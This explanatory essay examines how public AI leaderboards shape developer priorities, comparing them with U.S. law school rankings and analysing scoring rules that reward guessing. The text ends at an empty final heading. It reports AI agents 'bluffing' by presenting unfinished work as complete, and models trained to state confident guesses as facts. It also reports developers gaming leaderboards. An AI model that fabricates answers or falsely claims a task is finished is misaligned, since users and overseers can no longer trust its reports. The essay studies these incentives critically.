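# How public leaderboards reshape what AI developers optimise for

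## Public AI leaderboards and where their scores enter development

A public AI leaderboard is a web page that ranks artificial intelligence models by their scores on a set of tests or by the votes of people who have compared their answers. Most models on the best-known boards are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text in reply to a request, and many now also work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools over many steps. Businesses consult the boards when choosing a model, and developers quote them when launching one.

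Investors also look at leaderboards. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores on a single leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. That is an onlooker's estimate, but it explains why a company might care about its rank and begin to build models with it in mind.

### Three kinds of leaderboard

The oldest kind of leaderboard uses a fixed benchmark, a set of tasks and a scoring rule that are the same for every model. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs such tests on new models, describes several in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge, and a second language model checks each answer against the correct one. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer, and automatic tests check whether it passed. Every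 scoring rule includes a judgement about what matters. In AutomationBench-AA, a test of office-software tasks, a model that breaks a stated prohibition gets zero for the task, even if it completed the rest.

Other boards rank models by vote. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It later took the name LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. It is now a company that sells evaluations to model developers and other customers. The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), describes an open platform for collecting people's preferences between pairs of answers. A visitor types any request, two models reply side by side, and the visitor picks the better reply or calls a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By 22 November 2026, the text board of Arena (2026) had 9.2 million votes on 427 models.

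Arena visitors write their own questions, so there is no answer key to leak, but nobody controls what they ask or why they prefer one reply to another. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the requests concerned programming and AI. More than a thousand requests were only a greeting, such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Some votes are therefore noise, and many of the others reflect the tastes of software developers. Drawing on earlier research, Jung and colleagues also warn that preference votes do little to enforce factual correctness or honesty.

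Arena has since added boards that do not depend on such votes. Its agent board, which opened in June 2026, ranks models by outcomes in real working sessions, such as whether the user marks a task as successful. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in October 2026 it added an Alignment Index that tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims that a task is finished.

A composite index combines several benchmark scores into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. A ten-point gain across the coding tests therefore raises the index by 2.5 points, but if scores also fall by ten points across the science tests, the index stays the same. The kinds of leaderboard overlap, since in one of the nine tests AI judges compare pairs of finished work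 and Artificial Analysis turns their verdicts into a rating, much as Arena does with votes. Artificial Analysis calls the index a helpful synthesis but says it may not apply to every use.

### How votes become a rating

Arena computes its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that also serves in sport. The method gives every competitor a single number for strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

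P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models of equal strength each have a one-half probability of winning, and the stronger model's probability approaches one as the gap in strength grows. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. Arena adopted this method in December 2023 in place of Elo, the chess rating system. Elo updates ratings after every game because players improve and decline. A given version of a model mostly stays the same, so the order of the votes need not matter.

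For display, Arena stretches the strengths onto a chess-like scale, where the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A gap of 100 points means that the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the time, and a gap of 200 points about 76%. These predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change them.

The gaps at the top of the Arena leaderboard are small. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the runner-up, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 51% between the two. The model in fifteenth place, with 1,493 points, should beat the leader 45 times in 100. Six points separated fifth place from tenth. Ranks exaggerate differences that a user would struggle to notice. They can also reflect luck, because a model with 1,000 votes, the minimum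 for a listing, has a sampling error of roughly 20 points in either direction. Arena now shows a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst places that the uncertainty allows.

These calculations assume a fair sample of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions. Preferences must be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A can be expected to beat C, and a chain of comparisons must link every model to every other. Most importantly, sampling must be unbiased, which means that the comparisons behind a rating are representative of the model and were not selected for their results. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows the site to show some models more often than others and corrects for the difference by reweighting. Reweighting cannot correct the bias introduced when a developer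 tests several versions and publishes only the best score, because the highest of several noisy estimates is on average too high, even when every vote is genuine.

### From training run to launch

A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. Engineers may already use scores at this stage, comparing small trial models on public benchmarks to decide which mixture of text to use. Scores can also rise by accident if the training text contains test questions or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination.

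Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. Engineers show it worked examples, then reward the replies that human raters or automatic graders prefer, so the model produces more replies like them. A leaderboard directly shapes the model at this stage if the graders imitate Arena's voters or apply a benchmark's scoring rule. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it also shares the conversations with the developer to use in improving its models.

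Post-training typically leaves a developer to choose among several candidate versions, each better at some things than the others. Singh and colleagues point out that a clear lead on an Arena-style leaderboard can sway that choice. Arena invites this use by letting developers enter private variants, which are unreleased versions that appear under code names, and by telling visitors in its *FAQ* that their votes can "directly influence which models move forward".

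At launch, the developer decides which scores to include in the announcement. It also has some control over how the model appears on leaderboards. Arena, for example, lets the developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. After launch, the published ranking can influence plans for the next model, including which abilities get staff and computing time. The developer doesn't have to wait for public results to make any of these decisions, because it can run most public benchmarks in-house and act on the results long before outsiders see them.

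### Honesty and reliability

Honesty here means that a model tells the user what it has grounds to believe, admits when it is unsure, and does not flatter. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests honesty as one of six categories of behaviour, across 904 scenarios and 24 models, and has its own public leaderboard.

Reliability means being right consistently in use. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, robustness is whether it copes with reworded requests and faulty tools, predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success, and safety is how much damage its failures do. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, uses the same four parts and notes that average accuracy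 does not capture them.

Agents with the same average score can differ in consistency. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by taking the share p of repeated runs that succeed on each task, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over tasks. An agent that always solves the same five tasks out of ten and always fails the other five has a consistency of 1, because every p is 1 or 0. An agent that succeeds on half its runs at every task has a consistency of 0. Both average 50%, but only the first agent's user can learn which tasks to delegate. Even an agent that succeeds on 80% of independent runs will complete a task all five times in five attempts only 33% of the time, though it will almost certainly succeed at least once. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports a substantial gap of this kind for every model it covers.

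In tests of 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. This result does not show whether leaderboards contributed to the difference.

A model might climb a leaderboard while becoming less honest and less reliable. Suppose a user asks two versions of a model for the opening years of five little-known museums. The older version gives three correct years and answers "I don't know" for the other two. The newer version gives all five with equal confidence, but two are made up. A voter who does not check the answers will probably prefer the fuller list. A benchmark that counts only correct answers cannot rank the newer version lower either, because guesses are sometimes right and "I don't know" earns nothing. The newer version therefore climbs, although its two invented years may change on another day and the user cannot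 tell from the reply which years to check.

Agents show a related fault in real work when they sometimes present an unfinished job as complete, although they could have flagged the gap. Arena calls this "bluffing" and describes it as rarer than simply leaving work incomplete, but more consequential.

### Four effects that a rising score can hide

A model's score can rise without any change to the model. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena's leaderboard, entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052 points, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap widely, so chance could explain the gap. A developer free to publish the higher score can therefore gain places by luck, which misleads buyers but doesn't change the assistant people use. Since September 2025, Arena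 has marked the score of any model it tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in, which should reduce the effect of chance.

If a leaderboard leads a company to choose a different version of its model, collecting new votes would not undo that choice. The same team entered two late candidates for Aya Vision 32B, each stronger on different benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error just overlap here too, so part of the difference may be luck. To the extent that the difference is real, a company that follows the leaderboard ships a different product than it otherwise would have.

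Training on leaderboard data can raise a model's score substantially. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same budget, increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Such training is good engineering if Arena voters favour clear, correct answers, but it can harm users if voters favour confident answers even when they are wrong, because the model then learns to present guesses as facts.

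The slowest effect is on what people choose to work on. A company may move staff towards whatever the leaderboards measure, and a whole field may shift in the same way. Jung and colleagues borrow the phrase "AI as a sport" for a culture in which beating the score becomes the goal, and cite research showing that the field keeps reusing a small number of datasets. An experiment on a single model cannot detect this shift, so the evidence has to come from documents, the people involved, or what developers do after a leaderboard changes its rules. In each case, researchers must also rule out the possibility that developers were responding to customers who wanted the same abilities.

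## What studies of rankings outside AI found

Law schools in the United States are among the best-documented cases of organisations changing under a public ranking. *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked them since 1990 and has influenced them more than any other publication. Two sociologists, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, asked the people who run the schools how the ranking had affected their work. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), their best-known paper on the subject, takes the term "reactivity" from research methods, where it means a change in people's behaviour caused by being measured. Espeland and Sauder set out to explain this effect, which survey designers usually try to keep out of their data.

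### One magazine and 180 law schools

Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which the two researchers supplemented with visits to schools, observation at professional meetings and published statistics. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) reports that the project included 135 in-depth interviews. The interviewees were deans, admissions and careers directors, other administrators and faculty at more than 50 schools. People in these posts know why budgets or jobs changed, which admissions figures can't show. But they also had a grievance against the rankings, and people who resent a ranking may blame it for changes that would have happened anyway. In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited law schools signed a letter warning applicants about the rankings. There was also no comparison group, because the magazine ranked every accredited school.

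In those years *U.S. News* scored schools on four measures: opinion surveys of academics and practitioners (40%), selectivity of admissions (25%), graduates' success in finding work (20%), and faculty resources (15%). The magazine gave the top 50 schools numbered ranks and sorted the remaining 130 or so into three tiers, each listed alphabetically.

Espeland and Sauder identify two mechanisms by which such a list changes the schools on it. One is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into a common number. A school that trains public defenders for its own state and a school that supplies New York law firms share no natural unit of comparison, but the formula places one above the other. Qualities that the formula omits don't count. In their letter, the deans complained that it omitted the quality and accessibility of teachers, faculty scholarship, and the diversity of staff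 and students. The magazine also devised the weights itself, and a website that let applicants set their own showed that small changes reorder the list substantially. Sauder and Lancaster cite an earlier analysis by Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton, which found that the median Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score of a school's new students could alone account for 90% of the differences in rank.

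The other mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a belief and thereby make it true. If one of two equally good schools is ranked a few places lower by chance, and strong applicants then avoid it and donors lose interest, it becomes the weaker school. An administrator whose school had fallen from the second tier to the third described "a vicious cycle" in which students and employers both asked why they should bother with a third-tier school. The opinion surveys could also make rankings self-fulfilling if the academics and lawyers who fill them in are partly remembering last year's ranking, but the evidence for this is mixed. Richard Schmalbeck found in 2001 that a one-year fall did not hurt a school's reputation score in the next survey. Stake and Alexeev (2015), in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, found significant effects on both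 academics and lawyers, particularly for lower-ranked schools.

Two of the three kinds of consequence that Espeland and Sauder identify are changes in how schools used their resources and in what their staff did. Deans reported spending far more on marketing, including expensive brochures for the people who fill in the magazine's survey, and shifting scholarships from students who needed the money to students whose test scores would raise the median. Careers offices that had mainly counselled students began to focus on making the employment figure as high as possible.

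Some law schools also gamed the rankings with tactics that improved their statistics without improving legal education. Some encouraged applications from people they would never admit, because every rejection made the school look more selective. Others hired their own unemployed graduates for temporary jobs to raise their employment figures. Some placed applicants with low LSAT scores in part-time programmes, whose students the magazine did not count at the time.

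Gaming of this sort is the usual illustration of Goodhart's law, although the law began in monetary policy. In a 1975 conference paper, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. He was referring to the relationship between the money supply and other economic quantities, which had looked stable until British governments tried to base policy on it. The popular wording comes from a 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities, in which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". The median LSAT score, for example, is some guide to the strength of a class as long as schools admit people for many reasons. Once a school passes over better-qualified applicants to protect its median, a rise in the median no longer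 shows that the class is stronger.

Not everyone thought the ranking did harm. One dean, a self-described outlier, said that deans had once been free to pontificate about their programmes and that "now it's harder to pull the wool over people's eyes". People can be expected to change their behaviour in response to any measure they care about, and some of those changes may be improvements.

### What a change of rank was worth

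Sauder and Lancaster tried to measure how applicants respond to rankings, using admissions data for each school from 1996 to 2003. Their model compares each school with itself in other years, so lasting features such as location, reputation or public funding cancel out. It also accounts for national swings in the number of applicants. They estimated the following effects for the 50 schools with a numbered rank.

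| Outcome | Change for each place gained | Change for ten places |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | about +19 | about +190 |
| Share of applicants scoring 160 or more on the LSAT | +0.13 percentage points | +1.3 points |
| Share of applicants the school admits | −0.2 points | −2 points |
| Share of admitted applicants who enrol | +0.18 points | +1.8 points |

These effects are modest, but schools were gaining and losing students over differences that were mostly statistical noise. About 68% of the numbered schools changed rank in a typical year, mainly because their scores were so close together. The top of Arena's leaderboard has the same weakness, since the scores there are also close together.

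The University of Wisconsin dropped from 23rd to 43rd in the 1997 ranking, and the following year its applications fell from 1,915 to 1,536. At 19 applications a place, the model would predict a loss of 380, almost exactly the actual figure. But applications to first-tier schools fell by 9% on average, so the drop in rank could account for only about 200 of the lost applications. The University of Akron rose from the fourth tier to the third and gained 88 applications, an increase of 8%, compared with an average of 5% for schools that stayed in the fourth tier.

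Sauder and Lancaster also looked for the vicious cycle. They found that one extra percentage point of high-scoring applicants raised a school's later rank by half a place, and they describe a possible "spiraling effect". But their estimates suggest the effect would fade, because a ten-place fall reduces a school's share of high-scoring applicants by 1.3 percentage points, which in turn lowers its later rank by about two-thirds of a place. Rank was very persistent from year to year, so a school that fell by bad luck might well stay down, but the loss of applicants alone would not keep pushing it lower. Losses of donations or faculty, which the study did not measure, could add to the effect.

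Other studies suggest that rankings have little influence on applicants. *Law School Rankings Have Little Impact on Applicants' Choices, Study Finds*, on the trade site Tipping the Scales, reports a study that found at best a very weak correlation between changes in rank and applicants' choices, often in the wrong direction. The researchers concluded that law schools could safely ignore the ranking. *Law School Rankings* (2022), on the legal blog Credit Slips, presents a study that ranked schools by where admitted students chose to go. Students strongly preferred Yale, Stanford and Harvard, but drew no such sharp distinctions outside the top 20. Stake and Alexeev did find an effect on applicants, but employers' hiring and salaries did not follow changes in rank. The finding about employers is hard to reconcile with the law professor Russell Korobkin's well-known defence of the rankings, that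 their accuracy hardly matters so long as they help the best students and the best employers find each other.

Small changes in rank probably had small effects on applicants, perhaps smaller in some periods than in others. Yet deans reorganised admissions, scholarships and careers offices over differences that many applicants may barely have noticed, because they believed that applicants, trustees and donors were watching. So evidence that customers ignore AI leaderboards would not show that developers ignore them too.

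### Why the schools could not carry on as before

An older theory of organisations would suggest much less change. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because society expects them to, whether or not these help with the work. These structures often get in the way, so organisations keep them separate from the work itself, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers avoid close inspection, leave professionals to their own judgement and define success so that nobody can fail. In the paper's examples, hospitals treat patients without promising to cure them, and schools "produce students, not learning". Outsiders such as accreditors and trustees go along with this because they tend to accept credentials at face value.

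On this account, a law school should have been able to satisfy *U.S. News* on paper by appointing someone to manage the figures and printing brochures, while leaving teaching and admissions alone. In a second paper, *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland asked why that did not happen. Their answer draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote about how constant observation leads people to police themselves.

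Outsiders compile a school's ranking and publish it, so a dean cannot keep the result private. Trustees see it too, and one dean imagined them asking, "Hey, you're dropping; why should we give you more money?" The ranking also sets a norm, because it defines each school's position by its distance from the others. Over time, staff internalised this standard. Sauder and Espeland attribute this to fear of falling, the appeal of a number that a clever administrator might improve, and even resistance to the ranking. To attack the formula or work around it, administrators had to learn it in detail, and they ended up thinking in its terms.

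Meyer and Rowan put a limit on their theory that helps to explain the law school findings. Decoupling formal structure from actual work thrives where output is hard to judge. Where customers can judge it easily, a market tends to develop, and organisations have to keep their structures close to the work. A ranking makes a hard-to-judge service look easy to judge, and this effect depends less on the ranking's quality than on whether outsiders trust it.

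### Pressure to become alike

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, builds on Meyer and Rowan's idea to explain why organisations in the same field become so similar. It describes three pressures that produce this similarity, which it calls institutional isomorphism, whether or not the shared practices are efficient. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as governments or funders. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others, especially those that seem successful, when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members have similar training and carry their habits between employers.

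The original case was WNET, New York's public television station. In the Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio and Powell recall watching consultants there after the Reagan administration cut the station's government funding. The station was under pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, and professional staff who moved between employers brought similar structures with them.

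Imitation can also produce variety, because companies can copy different things from different companies. Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, studied how companies making acquisitions chose their investment bankers. They distinguished three kinds of imitation: copying what is common, copying what certain kinds of company do, and copying what has worked. Uncertainty increased the first and, to some extent, the second, but not the third. Companies copied what had worked only when the results were highly visible. Leaderboards make results highly visible, so they should favour copying the winners.

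In their review *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2008) warn that many researchers treated similarity between organisations as a reason why practices spread, when it is only a possible result. If every AI developer reports the same test, that shows a reporting practice has spread. Their models might still differ a great deal, just as Meyer and Rowan's organisations look alike on paper but vary in what they do.

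### Five predictions about AI developers

This research leads to testable predictions about AI. The first four follow from the law school studies and from DiMaggio and Powell, and the last follows from Meyer and Rowan.

1. Effort shifts to what the leaderboards score. When a prominent board begins to score a quality or gives it more weight, developers' next models should improve on it faster than on similar qualities that no board scores. The prediction fails if both improve at the same pace, or if the improvement was already under way before the board changed.
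2. Some of the improvement is gaming. Scores on a well-known public test should rise more than scores on fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the two rise together, developers have improved the underlying ability, whatever their motives were.
3. Developers increasingly report the same tests when they launch models. Lists that stay as varied as before would count against this. If the lists do converge, it still matters why: a test that large customers demand in contracts points to coercive pressure, while one that appears everywhere soon after a market leader uses it points to copying.
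4. Qualities that no board scores lose staff and attention. This is the prediction that matters most for honesty and the hardest to check from outside, because it concerns budgets and job assignments. A company that kept building up its work on, say, admitting uncertainty through years when no prominent board rewarded it would be evidence against.
5. Developers comply on paper and carry on as before. They publish the expected scores, but training and product decisions follow other considerations. If a board changed its rules, launch announcements would change and the models would not.

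The fifth prediction contradicts the first, at least when both are applied to the same company and the same quality. Researchers could therefore test the two against each other by comparing results before and after a rule change, as long as they measure both the product customers receive and the version on the leaderboard.

### Where the analogy is strong and where it breaks

The biggest difference between the two cases is that an AI developer can act on a score much more directly than a law school can. To raise its median LSAT score, a law school has to attract different students, one intake a year, and its professors can go on teaching much as they did. A developer can build the scoring rule into post-training and see the effect before release. Singh and colleagues more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-style requests just by changing the mix of training data. The predictions about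 effort and gaming are therefore considerably stronger for AI developers. Compliance on paper is less likely in its original form, because there are no professors in between who can ignore the measure, and every user of a model version gets the result of training it towards a score.

However, a developer can separate its score from its product in a different way, by entering one version of a model on a leaderboard and selling another. The nearest equivalent for law schools was the part-time programme, where a school could teach students the ranking did not count.

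*U.S. News* was nearly the only ranking of law schools, while AI developers face dozens of leaderboards and can quote whichever makes them look best. *Strength in Numbers?* (Sauder and Espeland, 2006) compared law schools with business schools, which several publications rank, and argued that having several rankings weakens the influence of each one. The number of AI leaderboards should therefore weaken the predictions about shared tests and neglected qualities. But it does not remove the pressure. Research on business schools also found that even small changes in a *Business Week* ranking provoked identity crises inside them. Composite indexes also undo some of the benefit by combining many tests into one number, and adding leaderboards does not help a quality that all of them leave out.

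The self-fulfilling prophecy looks weaker in AI. A law school's previous rank could affect its next score through the opinion surveys and through the test scores of the students it attracted. Earlier ranks don't directly affect scores on a fixed benchmark, and Arena hides the models' names until after the vote. A high rank might still help a developer win customers, recruits and money for computing, and so build a better model, but that effect is less direct and harder to separate from other causes.

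Buyers are also in a better position than law school applicants, who choose once and cannot try three years of classes first. A business can run several models on its own documents and switch if one disappoints. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, this should keep developers close to what customers need, and it gives some protection to qualities that no leaderboard scores. The protection is weakest where users cannot easily judge an answer. They will quickly notice a slow model or broken code, but they may never discover that a confidently stated date was invented. So if unscored qualities do suffer, honesty about uncertainty is more likely to suffer than speed.

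Some of the schools' gaming was possible because they supplied their own figures to the magazine. In 2011 the University of Illinois found that its law school had published inflated test scores and grades for several entering classes. Independent AI leaderboards run the tests themselves, which prevents simple misreporting, although developers still choose which in-house results to announce. Developers can also test their models repeatedly in private before anyone outside sees a score, whereas schools learned their rank when the magazine came out.

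When Yale and Harvard stopped cooperating with *U.S. News* in 2022, their law schools could rely on reputations far older than its ranking. A new AI developer has no such reputation and may need a leaderboard to get noticed, so leaderboards should put more pressure on newcomers than on established companies. None of the studies of law schools tests this directly.

DiMaggio and Powell would expect practices to converge among the leading AI developers, a handful of companies that watch one another closely and hire one another's staff. But having so few companies also makes the cause of any convergence hard to identify. Sauder and Lancaster could compare some 180 schools over eight years, which let them separate the effect of a difference of a few places in the rankings from other influences. Nobody can do that with a dozen companies whose products, customers and methods all change within months.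 Similar behaviour among them may reflect a leaderboard, a shared technical discovery or the same large customers, and researchers will rarely be able to tell which by counting cases.

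## Scoring rules that reward guessing: theory and a test

Researchers can work out what a benchmark's scoring rule rewards without observing any company. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) did this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for tests that mark every answer right or wrong. They argue that such tests favour models that guess, and that this helps explain why chatbots still state falsehoods with confidence, a fault known as hallucination. In April 2026, *Nature* published a revised version by the same four researchers, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), which adds an experiment on four leading models.

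### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. Guessing "September 10" gives it a 1 in 365 chance of scoring the point, while abstaining gives it none.

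Kalai and colleagues prove a general version in a few lines. If one of a finite number of possible answers must earn the point, at least one of them has some chance of being right. Giving that answer therefore has a higher expected score than any form of abstaining, even if the model has no idea which answer the grader will accept. The result also covers models that can search the web, because after a failed search they still have to choose between guessing and abstaining for a certain zero.

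Taking L points off for each wrong answer changes the calculation. Answering now earns, on average,

p − L(1 − p)

while abstaining still earns zero. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if p(1 + L) is greater than L, or

p > L / (1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the correctness threshold. Suppose a user asks a model for the year a museum opened. The table gives the average score for naming a year at four levels of confidence. Abstaining scores zero in every column.

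| Chance that the answer is right | L = 0 (threshold 0%) | L = 1 (threshold 50%) | L = 3 (threshold 75%) | L = 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 60% sure should name a year when L is 0 or 1, and say "I don't know" when L is 3 or 9. When there is no penalty for a wrong answer (L = 0), even a model that is 10% sure should guess.

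C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind for recognition systems in 1970, and exams such as India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers. The rule assumes that test-takers can judge how likely they are to be right. A model that assigns 95% confidence to a date it has made up will give that date under every penalty in the table.

### Two OpenAI models under three scoring rules

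SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, with each answer graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) to test whether models "know what they know". Their ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as possible and skip those it was unsure about. But developers often report only the share of correct answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example.

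OpenAI published all three grades for two of its smaller models. The last three rows of the table apply different penalties to those results.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 3 | −56 | −201 |

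On plain accuracy, the older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini. It answered 51 more questions in every hundred, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. Even a penalty of a twentieth of a point per error would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. But with a penalty of one point per error (L = 1), both models score less than a program that replies "I don't know" to everything. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered.

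Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for the *Nature* paper and got somewhat different figures. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and o4-mini 20.6%. They then told both models that there was no penalty and that they should always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. A buyer who took o4-mini's original lead for superior knowledge would therefore have been misled, because the lead came from its readiness to guess.

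### How common the rule is

Kalai and colleagues looked at four influential leaderboards in June 2025: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of the ten benchmarks used across these boards gave no credit for "I don't know". In SWE-bench, for example, a model tries to fix bugs in real software. A patch that fails the tests scores the same as an admission that the model found no fix, although a programmer would much rather have the admission.

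The tenth benchmark, WildBench, gives partial credit. A language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, where a reply that doesn't help solve the problem gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Guessing also matters much less on some of the benchmarks. IFEval, for example, checks whether a piece of writing follows instructions such as avoiding commas, which a model can hardly do by guessing. There were also exceptions outside the sample. HELM's separate safety board has a test of social bias in which the correct answer is often that nobody can tell, and newer tests such as AA-Omniscience penalise wrong answers.

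Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues object that this doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration score. Most headline scores developers competed on in mid-2025 rewarded guessing, at least on questions where a model could be unsure of the facts.

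### Open rubrics

If every benchmark penalised errors, benchmark designers would have to decide how large the penalty should be. The harm from an error depends on what the answer is for. A made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. If a test applied one penalty without announcing it, nothing in the test would indicate how cautious a model's answers should be, and developers would argue about whether the penalty was fair.

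Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. With a penalty of 1, for example, a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and the model is instructed to abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, it is instructed to give its best guess. The same questions can then produce a separate score for each penalty. A good model should do well on all of them, guessing when there is no penalty and abstaining more often when the penalty is high.

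The rule can also take the form of a reward for abstaining. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns t, where t is the correctness threshold. If abstaining earns 0.75, a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain, just as it does when errors cost 3 points. The two versions always give the same advice, because one score is a rescaling of the other:

penalty score = (reward score − t) / (1 − t)

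(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. The correct figure is 3, which the *Nature* version uses.)

Kalai and colleagues propose rewriting established benchmarks in this way. They think separate hallucination tests have little effect, because these tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards and a developer that does well on them may still fall behind on everything else.

### A consistency check on four models

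In February 2026 the team tested whether the scoring rule would affect the case for a simple safeguard. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer, and if not, it replied "I don't know". The check works because invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next. The table gives the average score per question without and with the safeguard.

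| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

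The safeguard lowered all four models' scores in the column for an unstated rule with no penalty, which is ordinary accuracy, so a team that judged it by accuracy alone would have rejected it. But it also removed many errors. The error rate is the difference between the first two columns, and GPT-5's fell from about 44% of questions to 14%.

When the models were told the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested, including L = 3 and L = 9. It also helped at L = 1 when the models weren't told about the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive. At L = 0, where errors carry no penalty and abstaining is pointless, the researchers instead had each model pick the better of its two answers. The resulting gains of one or two points show that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining no longer reduces accuracy.

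Stating the rule did improve the models' scores, even without a safeguard. Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and Claude Opus 4.5's plain accuracy rose nine points when the prompt told it to guess. The models also abstained more as the penalty grew, but far too little. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

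### Do models respond to penalties?

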